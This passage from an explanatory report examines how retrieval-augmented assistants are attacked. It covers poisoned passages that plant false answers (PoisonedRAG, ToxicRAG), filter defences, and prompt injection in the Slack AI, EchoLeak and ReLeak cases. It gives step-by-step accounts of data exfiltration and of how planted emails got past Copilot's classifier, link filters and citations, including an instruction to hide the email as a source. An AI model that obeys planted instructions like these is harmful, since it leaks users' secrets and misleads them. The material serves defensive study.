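and discards the passage if the density is 0.2 or more. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines this score with perplexity and two other measures in a small trained classifier. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, with the attacker again not knowing the retriever.

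| System | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No false passages | 9.0% | 90.7% |
| False passages, no filter | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| False passages, FilterRAG | 9.1% | 82.0% |
| False passages, ML-FilterRAG | 9.4% | 89.9% |

(The system without false passages scores 9% because the attacker's answer sometimes turned up in its replies anyway.)

FilterRAG brought attack success back to its normal level, but it also discarded unpoisoned passages, and the share of correct answers dropped by almost nine percentage points. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, criticise the field for relying on attack success to judge defences. They tested the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without each defence, and found that the defences themselves could introduce answers matching the attacker's. The defences also ranked differently depending on how answers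 were scored, for example when a judge counted an attack as successful only if the model endorsed the false answer, not if it merely mentioned it.

Edemacu and colleagues conclude that their methods come within 0.2% of a clean system, but their results support this only in the best case. With LLaMA-3 as the main model, ML-FilterRAG answered 54.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 66.5% for the clean system.

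The test was also artificial because the researchers arranged for every question to retrieve two false and two honest passages, then gave the main model two of the passages that survived the filter. This guaranteed that honest passages were available to replace the false ones, a guarantee the original attack did not include. They tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, and they trained the classifier on extra false passages that GPT-4o had written to imitate the originals.

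A more basic problem for chat is that the filter can remove honest messages along with false ones, as the invented valve shows. Asked for the maximum pressure of V-204, the small model would read the false message and answer "16 bar". Without "is" and "for", that message has six different words, and five of them (max, pressure, V-204, 16, bar) match the question or the answer. Its density is 5/6, or 0.83, so the filter removes it. The honest message "Max pressure for V-204 is 10 bar" has a density of 5/5, or 1.0, so the filter removes that too. Raising the threshold would not help, because the honest message scores higher than the false one. The manual's section, which also mentions gaskets and bolts, would score much lower, so the filter would probably keep it.

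A filter of this kind would therefore protect the technician mainly by removing short, direct answers, which are the reason for indexing chat. An organisation willing to lose those answers could leave the channel out of the knowledge base and do without the filter. Defences that compare several passages and take a vote, or that look up who wrote a passage, at least use evidence beyond the wording of one message.

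### From five passages to one

Planting five passages for every question is conspicuous, and in a chat channel it would mean posting the same claim five times in different words. Later researchers therefore limited the attacker to one passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, whose single passage labels the right answer as outdated and gives the false one as current. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, describes AuthChain, which uses a made-up chain of evidence with signs of authority.

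The most recent of these attacks combines the two ideas. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a passage of up to 220 words about how accepted knowledge has changed. The passage acknowledges the right answer, then describes invented events that overturned it and attributes the false answer to several institutions. A second step checks whether a model that reads only this passage gives the false answer, and revises the passage if not. The attacker knows the question but has no access to the target's retriever or language model.

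Lu and colleagues compared the attacks with one passage each, on 100 questions per collection. The ranges below cover four language models.

| Attack, one passage per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

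On MS-MARCO, 88% of the questions retrieved at least one planted passage with PoisonedRAG, but at most 43% received the false answer. With ToxicRAG, only 66% retrieved one, but 61% to 63% received the false answer, so when a ToxicRAG passage reached the model, the model nearly always gave the false answer.

These figures need more caution than the original ones. Lu and colleagues searched only part of each collection. For Natural Questions, they indexed just 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the knowledge base was false. On average, more than two of the five retrieved passages were planted. At most one of those concerned the question asked, and the rest took places that genuine passages might have filled. The attacks succeeded least often on MS-MARCO, where the index held 9,139 genuine passages, though the collections differ in other ways too. The four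 models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), each result comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different sets of questions. The researchers did not test any defence. A long narrative with many different words might well have a lower density than PoisonedRAG's compact passages and so get past FilterRAG, but neither group tested this.

The order of the attacks in the table still seems credible because the gap between PoisonedRAG and the other three is so wide. The order also matters for chat, because a false statement is more persuasive when it includes the old value and a reason for the change, and honest colleagues announce real changes the same way. The supervisor who fitted the stronger valve body would naturally have given the old limit, the new limit and the reason.

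### Results on newer models

PaLM 2 and the original GPT-4 are long out of date, and there is little evidence on whether newer models are harder to mislead. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested several newer models, but with a different poisoning attack and 15 trials each.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 15 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 7 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 60.0% |
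| Llama 4 | 14 | 93.3% |

With so few trials, only Llama 4 can be clearly distinguished from the other models. GPT-5.3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%, so its lead of one trial over GPT-4o and two over Claude is too small to be meaningful. The models differed much more in how often they passed on harmful content, which the study also counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6.7% of trials and GPT-4o in 86.7%. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may explain this difference, but it would not help with V-204, because a model can't recognize a pressure limit of 16 bar as dangerous without information about the valve.

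Some evidence suggests that the choice of model matters for false facts too. *Architecture Matters* (2026) reports that systems built on Claude were markedly more resistant than others in a large 2025 benchmark. None of these results is directly comparable with the 97% for GPT-4. A direct comparison would require running the original attack on the full collections with large models from 2026.

### How far the results carry over to chat

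All but one of these attackers knew the question they wanted to corrupt. *Confundo* (2026) objects that most methods assume a user will type the exact wording the attacker prepared for, which real users seldom do. The objection is fair, but the paraphrasing test partly answers it. Zou and colleagues meant paraphrasing as a defence, but it also simulates users wording the same question differently, and the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. However, GPT-4's paraphrases were complete, tidy questions, and a technician who types "204 limit??" gives the retriever much less to match.

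The exception is *MIRAGE* (2025), which assumes an attacker who knows neither the users' questions nor their topics. The attacker starts from a genuine document, generates questions that people might ask about it, and adjusts a false passage to suit all of them. The researchers then test the passage on real questions that were not used to write it.

In a workplace, the attacker needs less guesswork than this. Staff ask the same questions about the same machines, and a tag such as V-204 has no synonyms. Years of messages in the channel also show how colleagues phrase their questions. In the invented plant, a colleague's earlier question about V-204 ranked first in the technician's search.

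A chat thread may even supply both parts of the PoisonedRAG passage. Ericsson stores a message and its replies as one passage, so if a colleague asks a genuine question and someone answers it falsely, the stored passage contains the question followed by the false claim, the same structure Zou and colleagues built on purpose.

*Confundo* also points out that real systems split documents before indexing them, while earlier experiments inserted each false passage whole. Splitting could separate a false claim from the words meant to get it retrieved. This may protect a collection of long reports, but a chat message is usually short enough to be indexed whole.

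The better reason to expect lower success in chat is that it may contain more evidence against a false passage than the benchmarks do. The 115 to 127 honest passages that Lu and colleagues kept for Natural Questions were those marked as relevant to the 100 questions, so each question had little more than one. A busy maintenance channel might mention the limit of an important valve a dozen times, and the manual gives it as well. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences and found that the attacks worked well on five standard datasets but were much less effective on expanded versions of them. Anyone who uses success rates above 90% to predict results in a real deployment should mention this finding.

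However, contrary evidence does not always win. *ADMIT* (2025) attacked systems that check claims against retrieved evidence, where one would expect evidence to matter most. Its planted passages succeeded 86% of the time on average, although they made up less than one in a million of the texts. Honest messages also help only if the retriever returns them, and in the plant, the manual's figure of 10 bar never reached the model.

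Replies can correct a false message, but the experiments give mixed evidence on how much this helps. Some PoisonedRAG attacks failed because the false passage also mentioned the right answer, which the model then gave. A reply such as "no, still 10 bar" would likewise put the right answer into the stored thread. But every ToxicRAG passage is meant to mention the right answer as something people used to believe, and the models still mostly gave the new, false answer. So a correction probably works only if it is in the same thread and makes clear that 10 bar is the current limit.

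None of these experiments used workplace chat, so any estimate for it is a judgement. If many people have answered a question correctly in the channel, and the retriever returns some of their answers, a single false message should succeed less often than the 44% to 54% measured when one of five retrieved passages was false. A question that only one or two messages have answered is much closer to the original experiment, in which the model read little besides the attacker's text. Staff have particular reason to ask an assistant those questions, because the answers are hard to find elsewhere.

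## Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot: instructions hidden in messages

The passages in the PoisonedRAG experiment could only make a model give a wrong answer. A planted instruction can also leak private data, because a workplace assistant often searches material that the attacker cannot see, such as the user's private messages. If the model reads the instruction alongside that material, it can include the private text in its answer in a form that sends the text outside the organisation. Researchers demonstrated this against Slack AI in August 2024 and against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and 2026. Neither the researchers nor the two companies have reported a real theft by these methods.

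### The attack on Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in an organisation's Slack workspace. It searches the private channels the user belongs to and all the public channels, including those the user never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes how an attacker with an account in the workspace could use this search to steal an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. The demonstration had five steps.

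1. The victim saved the key in a private channel that had no other members.
2. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted one message there. It began with the name of the key and then gave the text that the assistant should display: an error notice with a link labelled "click here to reauthenticate". The link led to the attacker's website, and its address ended in the word "confetti", which the message told the model to replace with the real key.
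3. The victim asked Slack AI for the key. The search returned both messages, and Slack AI put them into the same prompt.
4. The model followed the instruction and displayed the error notice, with the real key now inside the link's address.
5. When the victim clicked, the browser sent that address to the attacker's website, where the attacker could read the key in the server's log.

The attacker never gained access to the private channel. The model read it with the permissions of the victim, who was entitled to see both messages.

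The planted message met the same two conditions as a PoisonedRAG passage. The name of the key matched the question, so the search retrieved the message, and the rest of its text determined the answer. But the attacker did not have to know the secret, because the model filled it in. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, stresses that the API key was only an example and that other private details could be leaked the same way. The attacker might not have to name the secret, since PromptArmor's query also retrieved other messages about API keys.

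Slack AI's answer cited only the victim's private channel, although Slack's rule, as PromptArmor describes it, required it to cite every message that contributed. The attacker's post was also missing from the first page of search results. A victim who checked the source would have found their own genuine message, and an investigator would have had little evidence linking the answer to the attacker's channel. If the software, rather than the model, had listed every passage in the prompt, the list would have included the post.

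PromptArmor also showed a phishing variant that doesn't take anything from a private channel. The attacker's message names a person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asks Slack AI to summarise that person's messages for the day, the answer contains a link to the attacker's site, again labelled as a request to log in. This time the answer cited the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations depended partly on chance.

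On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor warned that attackers might no longer need an account. An employee could download a PDF containing an instruction in white text on a white page and upload it to Slack without noticing the instruction. The firm had finished testing before the change, so it had not tested this attack, but it thought the attack highly likely to work and advised administrators to restrict Slack AI's use of files.

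### Slack's reply and its later protections

Slack asked for more information twice, then replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that all members of a workspace can search its public channels, including those they have not joined, and called this "intended behavior". This was accurate, but it did not address the danger that a public message could control what the assistant did with a private one. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand this danger, although PromptArmor credited Slack's security team with answering promptly and trying to understand.

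PromptArmor published its report on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* quotes a second statement, in which Slack said the patch would prevent attackers from exploiting the issue. Slack did not explain in either statement what the patch changed. It may have blocked the link, narrowed the search or reworded the prompt, and these changes would protect against very different ranges of attack.

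Slack has since described its protections in more detail. *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) lists safety instructions in the prompt, "context engineering" to reduce prompt injection, URL filtering against phishing, and checks on the output. It also describes content filters that analyse users' queries for attacks. Administrators can adjust these filters. According to a July 2026 version of Slack's guide, the lowest setting turns them off but leaves the other protections running.

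URL filtering is the protection most clearly relevant to the 2024 attack, since both variants depended on a link. A filter on queries would not have helped, because the victim's question was harmless. Slack also promises that its AI features use only material the user is allowed to see, but that was already true during the attack. In its security FAQ, Slack says that answers "may include" citations, which does not guarantee that an answer will cite every message it draws on. Administrators worried about files can disable all file results or only those from external drives, according to Slack's *Privacy Principles*. Slack gives no test results in any of these documents, so customers cannot learn from them how often an attack gets past the protections.

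### EchoLeak: an email from outside the organisation

The Slack attacker needed an account in the workspace, but anyone who knew an employee's email address could add text to what Microsoft 365 Copilot searched by sending an email. Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, searches the user's mailbox along with files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security used this to extract private data. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

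The attacker did not know what the employee would ask, so the email had to match many possible questions. The researchers wrote one long email with sections on common topics such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. If Copilot split the email into passages, each passage would have its own embedding and could match a different question. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

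The researchers had also considered a subtler method, scattering random characters through copies of the same text. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between two unrelated topics. A language model could presumably still read the altered text. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and the plain headings were enough.

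Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attack still had to get past several protections.

| Protection | Purpose | How the email got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Stop instructions to an AI before they reach the model | It addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from answers | It made Copilot write the link in a format that the filter did not recognise |
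| List of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown sites | It used an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf |
| Citations | Tell the user which sources contributed | It asked the recipient never to mention the email, for compliance reasons |

The attack used an image instead of an ordinary link because browsers load images automatically. The private data was part of the image's address, so the browser sent it out as soon as the answer appeared. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, without clicking a link.

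The classifier's failure matters most for workplace chat. An instruction to a machine is easier to detect than a false pressure limit, but only if it is recognizable as an instruction to a machine. Colleagues send each other requests all day, and an instruction worded as a request to a colleague looks much like the rest. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that there are few good examples of real injections for training a classifier. He thinks the clearest warning sign was that an untrusted email from outside referred to the trusted data around it, telling its reader to take the most sensitive information from the context.

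Aim Security's researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May. The flaw became public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, it had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to act. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked link format from incoming external content. It adds that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some situations.

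Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that EchoLeak was the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Researchers had already demonstrated a similar theft on Copilot that required a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the flaw behind it, which was found in February 2024 and which Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with a malicious email, which made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link for the user to click.

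### ReLeak: new routes in 2026

A year later, the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click attacks on Copilot that start with an email (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). The attacks again got past Microsoft's injection protections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers this time used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the team's finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement.

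The three attacks differed in how the data left.

- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it. (TechRadar names Teams as the service.)
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and a Microsoft background service later visited the link.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data straight to an outside server, although its code was supposed to run without network access.

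The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

A demonstration proves that a route existed but doesn't show how often it would work. Still, ReLeak is good evidence that patching individual routes has limits. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, but instructions in an email could still steer the model. Two of the three new routes used Copilot's ability to create files and run code, so giving an assistant more functions also gives it more ways to send data out.

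### An instruction in a network log

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* does provide success rates, but for a different kind of message. Its researchers tested an assistant that summarises network logs for security staff. When a browser requests a web page, it sends a short label identifying itself, which the server records in the log. An attacker can write anything in the label, and so can add text to the log without an account or an employee's email address.

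In the test, the label contained an instruction intended to put the attacker's email address into the summary. One model wrote that, under the security team's protocol, staff should report the problem directly to that address. An analyst who did so would have alerted the attacker to the investigation.

The researchers tested five open models under nine conditions, for a total of 2,250 runs. The attack succeeded in 362 of them (16.1%). They also recorded whether the search had retrieved the planted entry. Without that record, a success rate of zero could mean either that the model didn't follow the instruction or that it never received it.

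| Number of log entries | One planted entry | Repeated planted entries | Planted entry worded like a security alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (not retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (not retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

The nine rates are consistent with the total of 362 successes, but the overall rate of 16.1% means little by itself. Two of the nine conditions, both with only ten log entries, produced 290 of the successes, or 80%. The overall rate would have been higher if more small logs had been tested, and lower with more large ones.

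The test also covered few situations. Each condition appears to have used one set of logs and one wording of the attack, so the runs mostly repeated the same trial. Oddly, the search missed the alert-like entry among 50 log entries but always found it among 100, which suggests that retrieval depended on details of the logs. The models were small and old by 2026 standards, and their average rates ranged from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. According to the project, a model with a low rate may simply be bad at following any instruction. It is unclear from the write-up whether a summary that flagged the address as suspicious would have counted as a success.

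With 50 log entries, the model received the single planted entry every time but never followed it, so surrounding material can weaken an instruction even when the search retrieves it. Repeating the instruction did not reliably help the attacker, unlike in the PoisonedRAG experiment, where each additional false passage made the false answer more likely. With ten log entries, repetition cut the instruction's success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%. With 50, it raised the rate from 0% to 14.0%, and one model, Mistral 7B, accounted for most of that rise. The project suggests that the models may have treated the repeated entries as noise. That would explain the drop in the small logs but not the rise in the larger ones.

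### Marking retrieved text as data

All these attacks succeed because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. The simplest remedy is to mark the start and end of each retrieved message and tell the model, in the developer's standing instruction, to use the marked text as information and never obey it. Reddy and Gujral recommend this for all content from outside an organisation. It takes little work, and the assistant can still answer from the messages.

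However, the markers and the warning are just text in the same prompt, so the model may still follow the planted instruction. The Emerging Evaluations Project, whose test prompt contained no such warning, advises developers to add one but not to rely on it as the main control. An attacker might also type a copy of the closing marker, so that the rest of the message appears to be outside the untrusted text. A similar forgery worked on the author lines in Ask Astro. The system can prevent marker forgery by stripping copies of the marker from incoming messages or generating a new, unpredictable marker for each prompt.

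Developers can add a classifier that screens retrieved text before the main model receives it. But in Copilot, Microsoft's classifier failed against EchoLeak in 2025, and its injection protections failed against ReLeak in 2026. Both attacks came from specialists who had time to keep rewording their emails. A classifier can still catch cruder attempts, such as an email that openly tells Copilot to ignore its previous instructions.

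The security organisation OWASP, whose guidance the Emerging Evaluations Project summarises, recommends checking the assistant's output and proposed actions as well as its input. One of these checks compares a proposed action with what the user asked for. It might have caught the Slack attack, because retrieving an API key does not require displaying a login link to an unknown website. It would be less useful if the user had asked for a link or given the assistant a broad task, such as dealing with the day's email.

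### Limiting whose messages the assistant may retrieve

An organisation can reduce the risk by deciding whose messages the assistant may use, because a model cannot follow an instruction it never receives. In the network-log test, the attack never succeeded when the search missed the planted entry. Reddy and Gujral propose that the assistant should draw on internal sources by default and include external ones only when the user asks for them. They argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. However, a table in their paper rates this control as ineffective against zero-click theft. The table's ratings are theoretical, since Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments.

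A similar rule for Slack AI would have excluded public channels that the user had not joined. That would have stopped PromptArmor's demonstration as the firm staged it, but an attacker could post the same message in a busy channel that the victim had joined. The rule would also remove a major benefit of the assistant, its ability to find answers in channels the user has never heard of. A narrower rule, such as ignoring channels with only one member, would preserve more of this benefit, but an attacker could easily evade it with a second account.

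Rules based on the sender also miss text that a trusted person passes on. In PromptArmor's PDF scenario, an employee uploads the file, so the system would treat the attacker's words as internal. A forwarded email or a quotation pasted into a chat raises the same problem.

NVIDIA advises developers to restrict who can contribute and the format and content of what they contribute. For narrow applications, it suggests limiting the length of entries and having a person review any with unusual embeddings. A length limit might have blocked the long email in EchoLeak, but Ravia points out that an attacker can cover the same range of topics with several short emails, and chat messages are already short.

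### Blocking the ways out

Even when the model follows an instruction to steal data, the attacker still needs a way to get the data out. To prevent this, developers can remove links and images from answers, or allow only addresses on an approved list. A program can enforce these rules without judging what a message means. Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, had a similar flaw. Amazon took the strictest approach and, according to *Trust No AI*, stopped displaying links altogether, so users can no longer click through to a source.

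Lists of approved sites have a worse record, because an approved service may pass the data on. In EchoLeak that service was part of Teams, and in ReLeak it was Bing. The Next Web reports that a related attack in June 2026, SearchLeak, began with a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which ordinary URL filters were unlikely to flag. The attacker's instruction was in the link rather than in a stored message, but one click was enough to expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files. According to Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, the data at risk included one-time login codes.

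ReLeak also showed that strict browser rules do not always stop zero-click theft, although Reddy and Gujral had expected a year earlier that they would. Such rules can block an image in an answer, but in two of the three ReLeak attacks the data did not leave through the browser. In one, a background service visited the link, and in the other, Copilot's own program contacted the server. Developers therefore have to control the network access of every component that handles the assistant's output, and check it again whenever the assistant gains a new function.

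Blocking links doesn't stop an instruction from changing the answer. In the network-log test, the summary contained an ordinary email address that an analyst could copy by hand. A planted instruction could also tell an assistant to give out a telephone number or leave a safety warning out of its summary.

### Keeping untrusted text away from private data

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), a comment on Ravia's report, describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Slack AI and Copilot both had all three. Developers cannot yet make a model reliably ignore malicious text, and a new way to send data out of Copilot has appeared each year. The remaining option is to keep models that are exposed to malicious text from accessing private data.

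One defence is to group sources by how far the organisation trusts them and build each answer from only one group. Reddy and Gujral call this context segregation. Slack AI could then have searched the victim's private channel or the public channels, but it could not have put messages from both into one prompt. The attacker's instruction might still have reached the model, but the key would not have been in the same prompt.

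OWASP's guidance describes a more flexible design with two models. One reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools, while the other controls the tools and does not read that text directly. What the first model passes to the second has to be tightly restricted. A date or a price in a fixed format leaves no room for an instruction, but a free-text summary could include one.

In principle, separation is the strongest of these controls, because a model cannot leak what is not in its prompt. The attacks on Slack AI and Copilot do not show how well it works in practice, since both products mixed trusted and untrusted text at the time. Separation also limits the assistant more than the other controls do. For example, an employee who asks whether a supplier's emailed quote fits the department's budget needs an answer that draws on both an outside email and a private file. The assistant could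 ask for permission before combining them, but people who see such requests many times a day will probably approve them without much thought.

Separation also doesn't protect users from a bad answer. The phishing variant of the Slack attack worked without any private data, and so does a false statement with no instruction in it. If the technician asked about V-204 and the assistant searched only the maintenance channel, it would reveal no private data but would still give the wrong answer of 16 bar.

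## Jokes and planted posts from public platforms repeated as fact

An AI system can give a false answer like 16 bar without an attacker. In April and May 2024, the social network X and Google published AI-written text that presented jokes from public platforms as fact. The people who wrote the jokes were not trying to mislead a machine, and nobody checked the jokes before the systems used them.

### Bricks in Sacramento

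On 16 April 2024, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game his team lost to the Sacramento Kings. Basketball fans call a bad miss a "brick". Grok, the chatbot built into X, then wrote a news item claiming that people had accused Thompson of vandalising houses in Sacramento with bricks. Grok added that the authorities were investigating, that bricks had shattered windows and that nobody had reported injuries. Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* quotes the full item, which was fifth among X's trending stories when Engadget wrote about it.

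The feature's design made this kind of error likely. X's owner, Elon Musk, explained soon afterwards that Grok sometimes analysed tens of thousands of posts for one summary but did not use the text of news articles. "It's summarizing what people say on X," he told Alex Kantrowitz in TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*. An accurate summary would have reported that fans were joking about a bad game. Users were also repeatedly copying and reposting the joke, according to Know Your Meme's *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal* (2024). The Decoder (2024) reported that Grok had made a similar mistake a week earlier with jokes about the sun "disappearing" in a solar eclipse.

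X's only safeguard for readers was small print saying that Grok could make mistakes and asking them to verify its output. Fans responded to the story by posting mock confirmations, which gave a system that reads only posts further apparent evidence for it.

Musk promised better citations, but Grok-3 still drew on X posts when his company xAI launched it in 2025. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Musk saw this as making X an authoritative source of news. In July 2025, xAI also told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to PolitiFact. That instruction concerned opinions, but it was unlikely to encourage Grok to prefer a newspaper's account to a popular post.

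### Glue on pizza

A month after the Thompson story, Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written answers above its search results, to everyone in the United States. One of them advised a user whose cheese was sliding off a pizza to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Fortune (2024) and 404 Media both traced the advice to a Reddit comment posted 11 years earlier, apparently as a joke.

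Google first said that such errors came from "extremely rare queries", according to The Daily Dot. In a later blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google said it had built the system to show only information that top web results supported, so it seldom made things up. In this case, the support came from "sarcastic or troll-y content" on a forum. Google also discussed an answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly any serious pages address that question, a gap Google calls a "data void", and the AI Overview used a satirical article about it that a geological software company had republished.

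Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice. It also stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of question. 9to5Google reports that the glue advice later came back when people asked how much glue to add to pizza, this time sourced from news articles about the original mistake. Excluding Reddit would not have prevented this, because the joke now appeared on the websites of established news organisations. Google then seems to have disabled the answer.

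Two years later, Google made forum posts more prominent. In May 2026 it announced that AI answers would include a section of quotations from Reddit and other public discussions, according to MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026). The section gives the writer's name or handle, or the name of the community, so readers can see where a statement came from. But Google sometimes labels the section "Expert Advice", although it can't tell from a handle whether the writer is an expert. "Community Perspectives", the heading it uses for some other questions, is more accurate.

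Recent audits suggest that forum jokes cause only a small part of the errors that remain. The AI company Oumi tested 4,326 searches for *The New York Times* and found that the answers were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* adds that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources. Accurate answers cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%, a difference too small to show that Facebook posts caused the errors. (Google objected that the test questions themselves contained mistakes.)

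WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes a larger audit of 55,393 searches. AI Overviews relied less on user-generated content than the ordinary first page of results and cited sources with higher credibility scores, but the cited pages contradicted or did not support about 11% of the claims. Better sources would not correct those errors, because they arose in summarizing the sources.

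### One comment on a page that agents keep finding

Someone selling a product can plant a post for AI systems to repeat as fact. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tests this on agents that run many web searches for one question and write a long report with references. The researchers, from Cornell Tech, found that different searches on the same topic often led to the same few public discussions. Planting a post in those discussions may therefore work even though an attacker cannot predict the agents' searches, which makes them seem harder to poison than a fixed knowledge base.

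They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where the public can post, and more than half of those were on Reddit. To find the most useful page for an attacker, they measured each page's recurrence:

ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q 1[u ∈ R(q)]

A page's recurrence is the share of questions on one topic for which an agent retrieves it. One YouTube video had a recurrence of 1 for OmniThink, which retrieved it for all 11 questions in a comparison of two vacuum cleaners.

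The attacker in this study can post a comment or edit a wiki, and can use the same search engine as the agent, but does not control the search engine, the agent or its language model. The researchers placed a program between the agent and the search results, and posted nothing on real websites. Whenever the agent retrieved the chosen page, the program added a short advertisement for an invented product or business. In the main test, it added about 13 words to the search engine's short extract from the page. In another, it added about 130 words to the end of the full Reddit thread, on three pages per topic instead of one.

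| Agent | Extract, one page: agent retrieved the planted text | Extract, one page: report named the invented product | Full thread, three pages: agent retrieved the planted text | Full thread, three pages: report named the invented product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 35.7% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 75.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 61.7% | 18.3% |

Reports named the product only when the agent had retrieved the planted text, so the overall rate is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance that a report then names the product. For Co-STORM with one page, that is 0.606 × 0.506, or 30.7%. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51%, which is higher because it counts only the runs in which the agent retrieved the planted text.

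In the full-thread test, the planted words made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, but agents that retrieved them named the product in 30% to 53% of their reports. The agents had no step for comparing a comment with the rest of its thread.

The planted text's success depended heavily on the topic. After retrieving an advertisement for an invented dating app, Co-STORM and STORM named the app in 73% and 82% of their reports, respectively. For an invented cryptocurrency, the figures were 30% and 0%. None of the agents retrieved the planted text about weight-loss supplements, because few public discussions came up repeatedly for questions on that topic.

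After the researchers released an early version of the paper, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers in this way. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums, mostly about compounds with little reliable evidence. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 questions and named the invented compound in its reports for 46, or 10% of all the questions.

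The experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose each page by looking at the agents' searches, and the model that wrote the advertisements saw 80% of the questions. In the main test, they also put the planted words into the search extract, whereas a real attacker cannot choose which words Google will show. The full-thread results avoid this last problem and are probably the better guide. On the other hand, they always put the planted text at the end of the thread, while an attacker with a few fake accounts could vote it higher.

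All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. The researchers could not attack commercial agents without publishing false claims on the live web, but they counted those agents' references. Public posts made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI Deep Research. An attack through forum posts would probably affect OpenAI's agent much less, though an agent can read a page without citing it.

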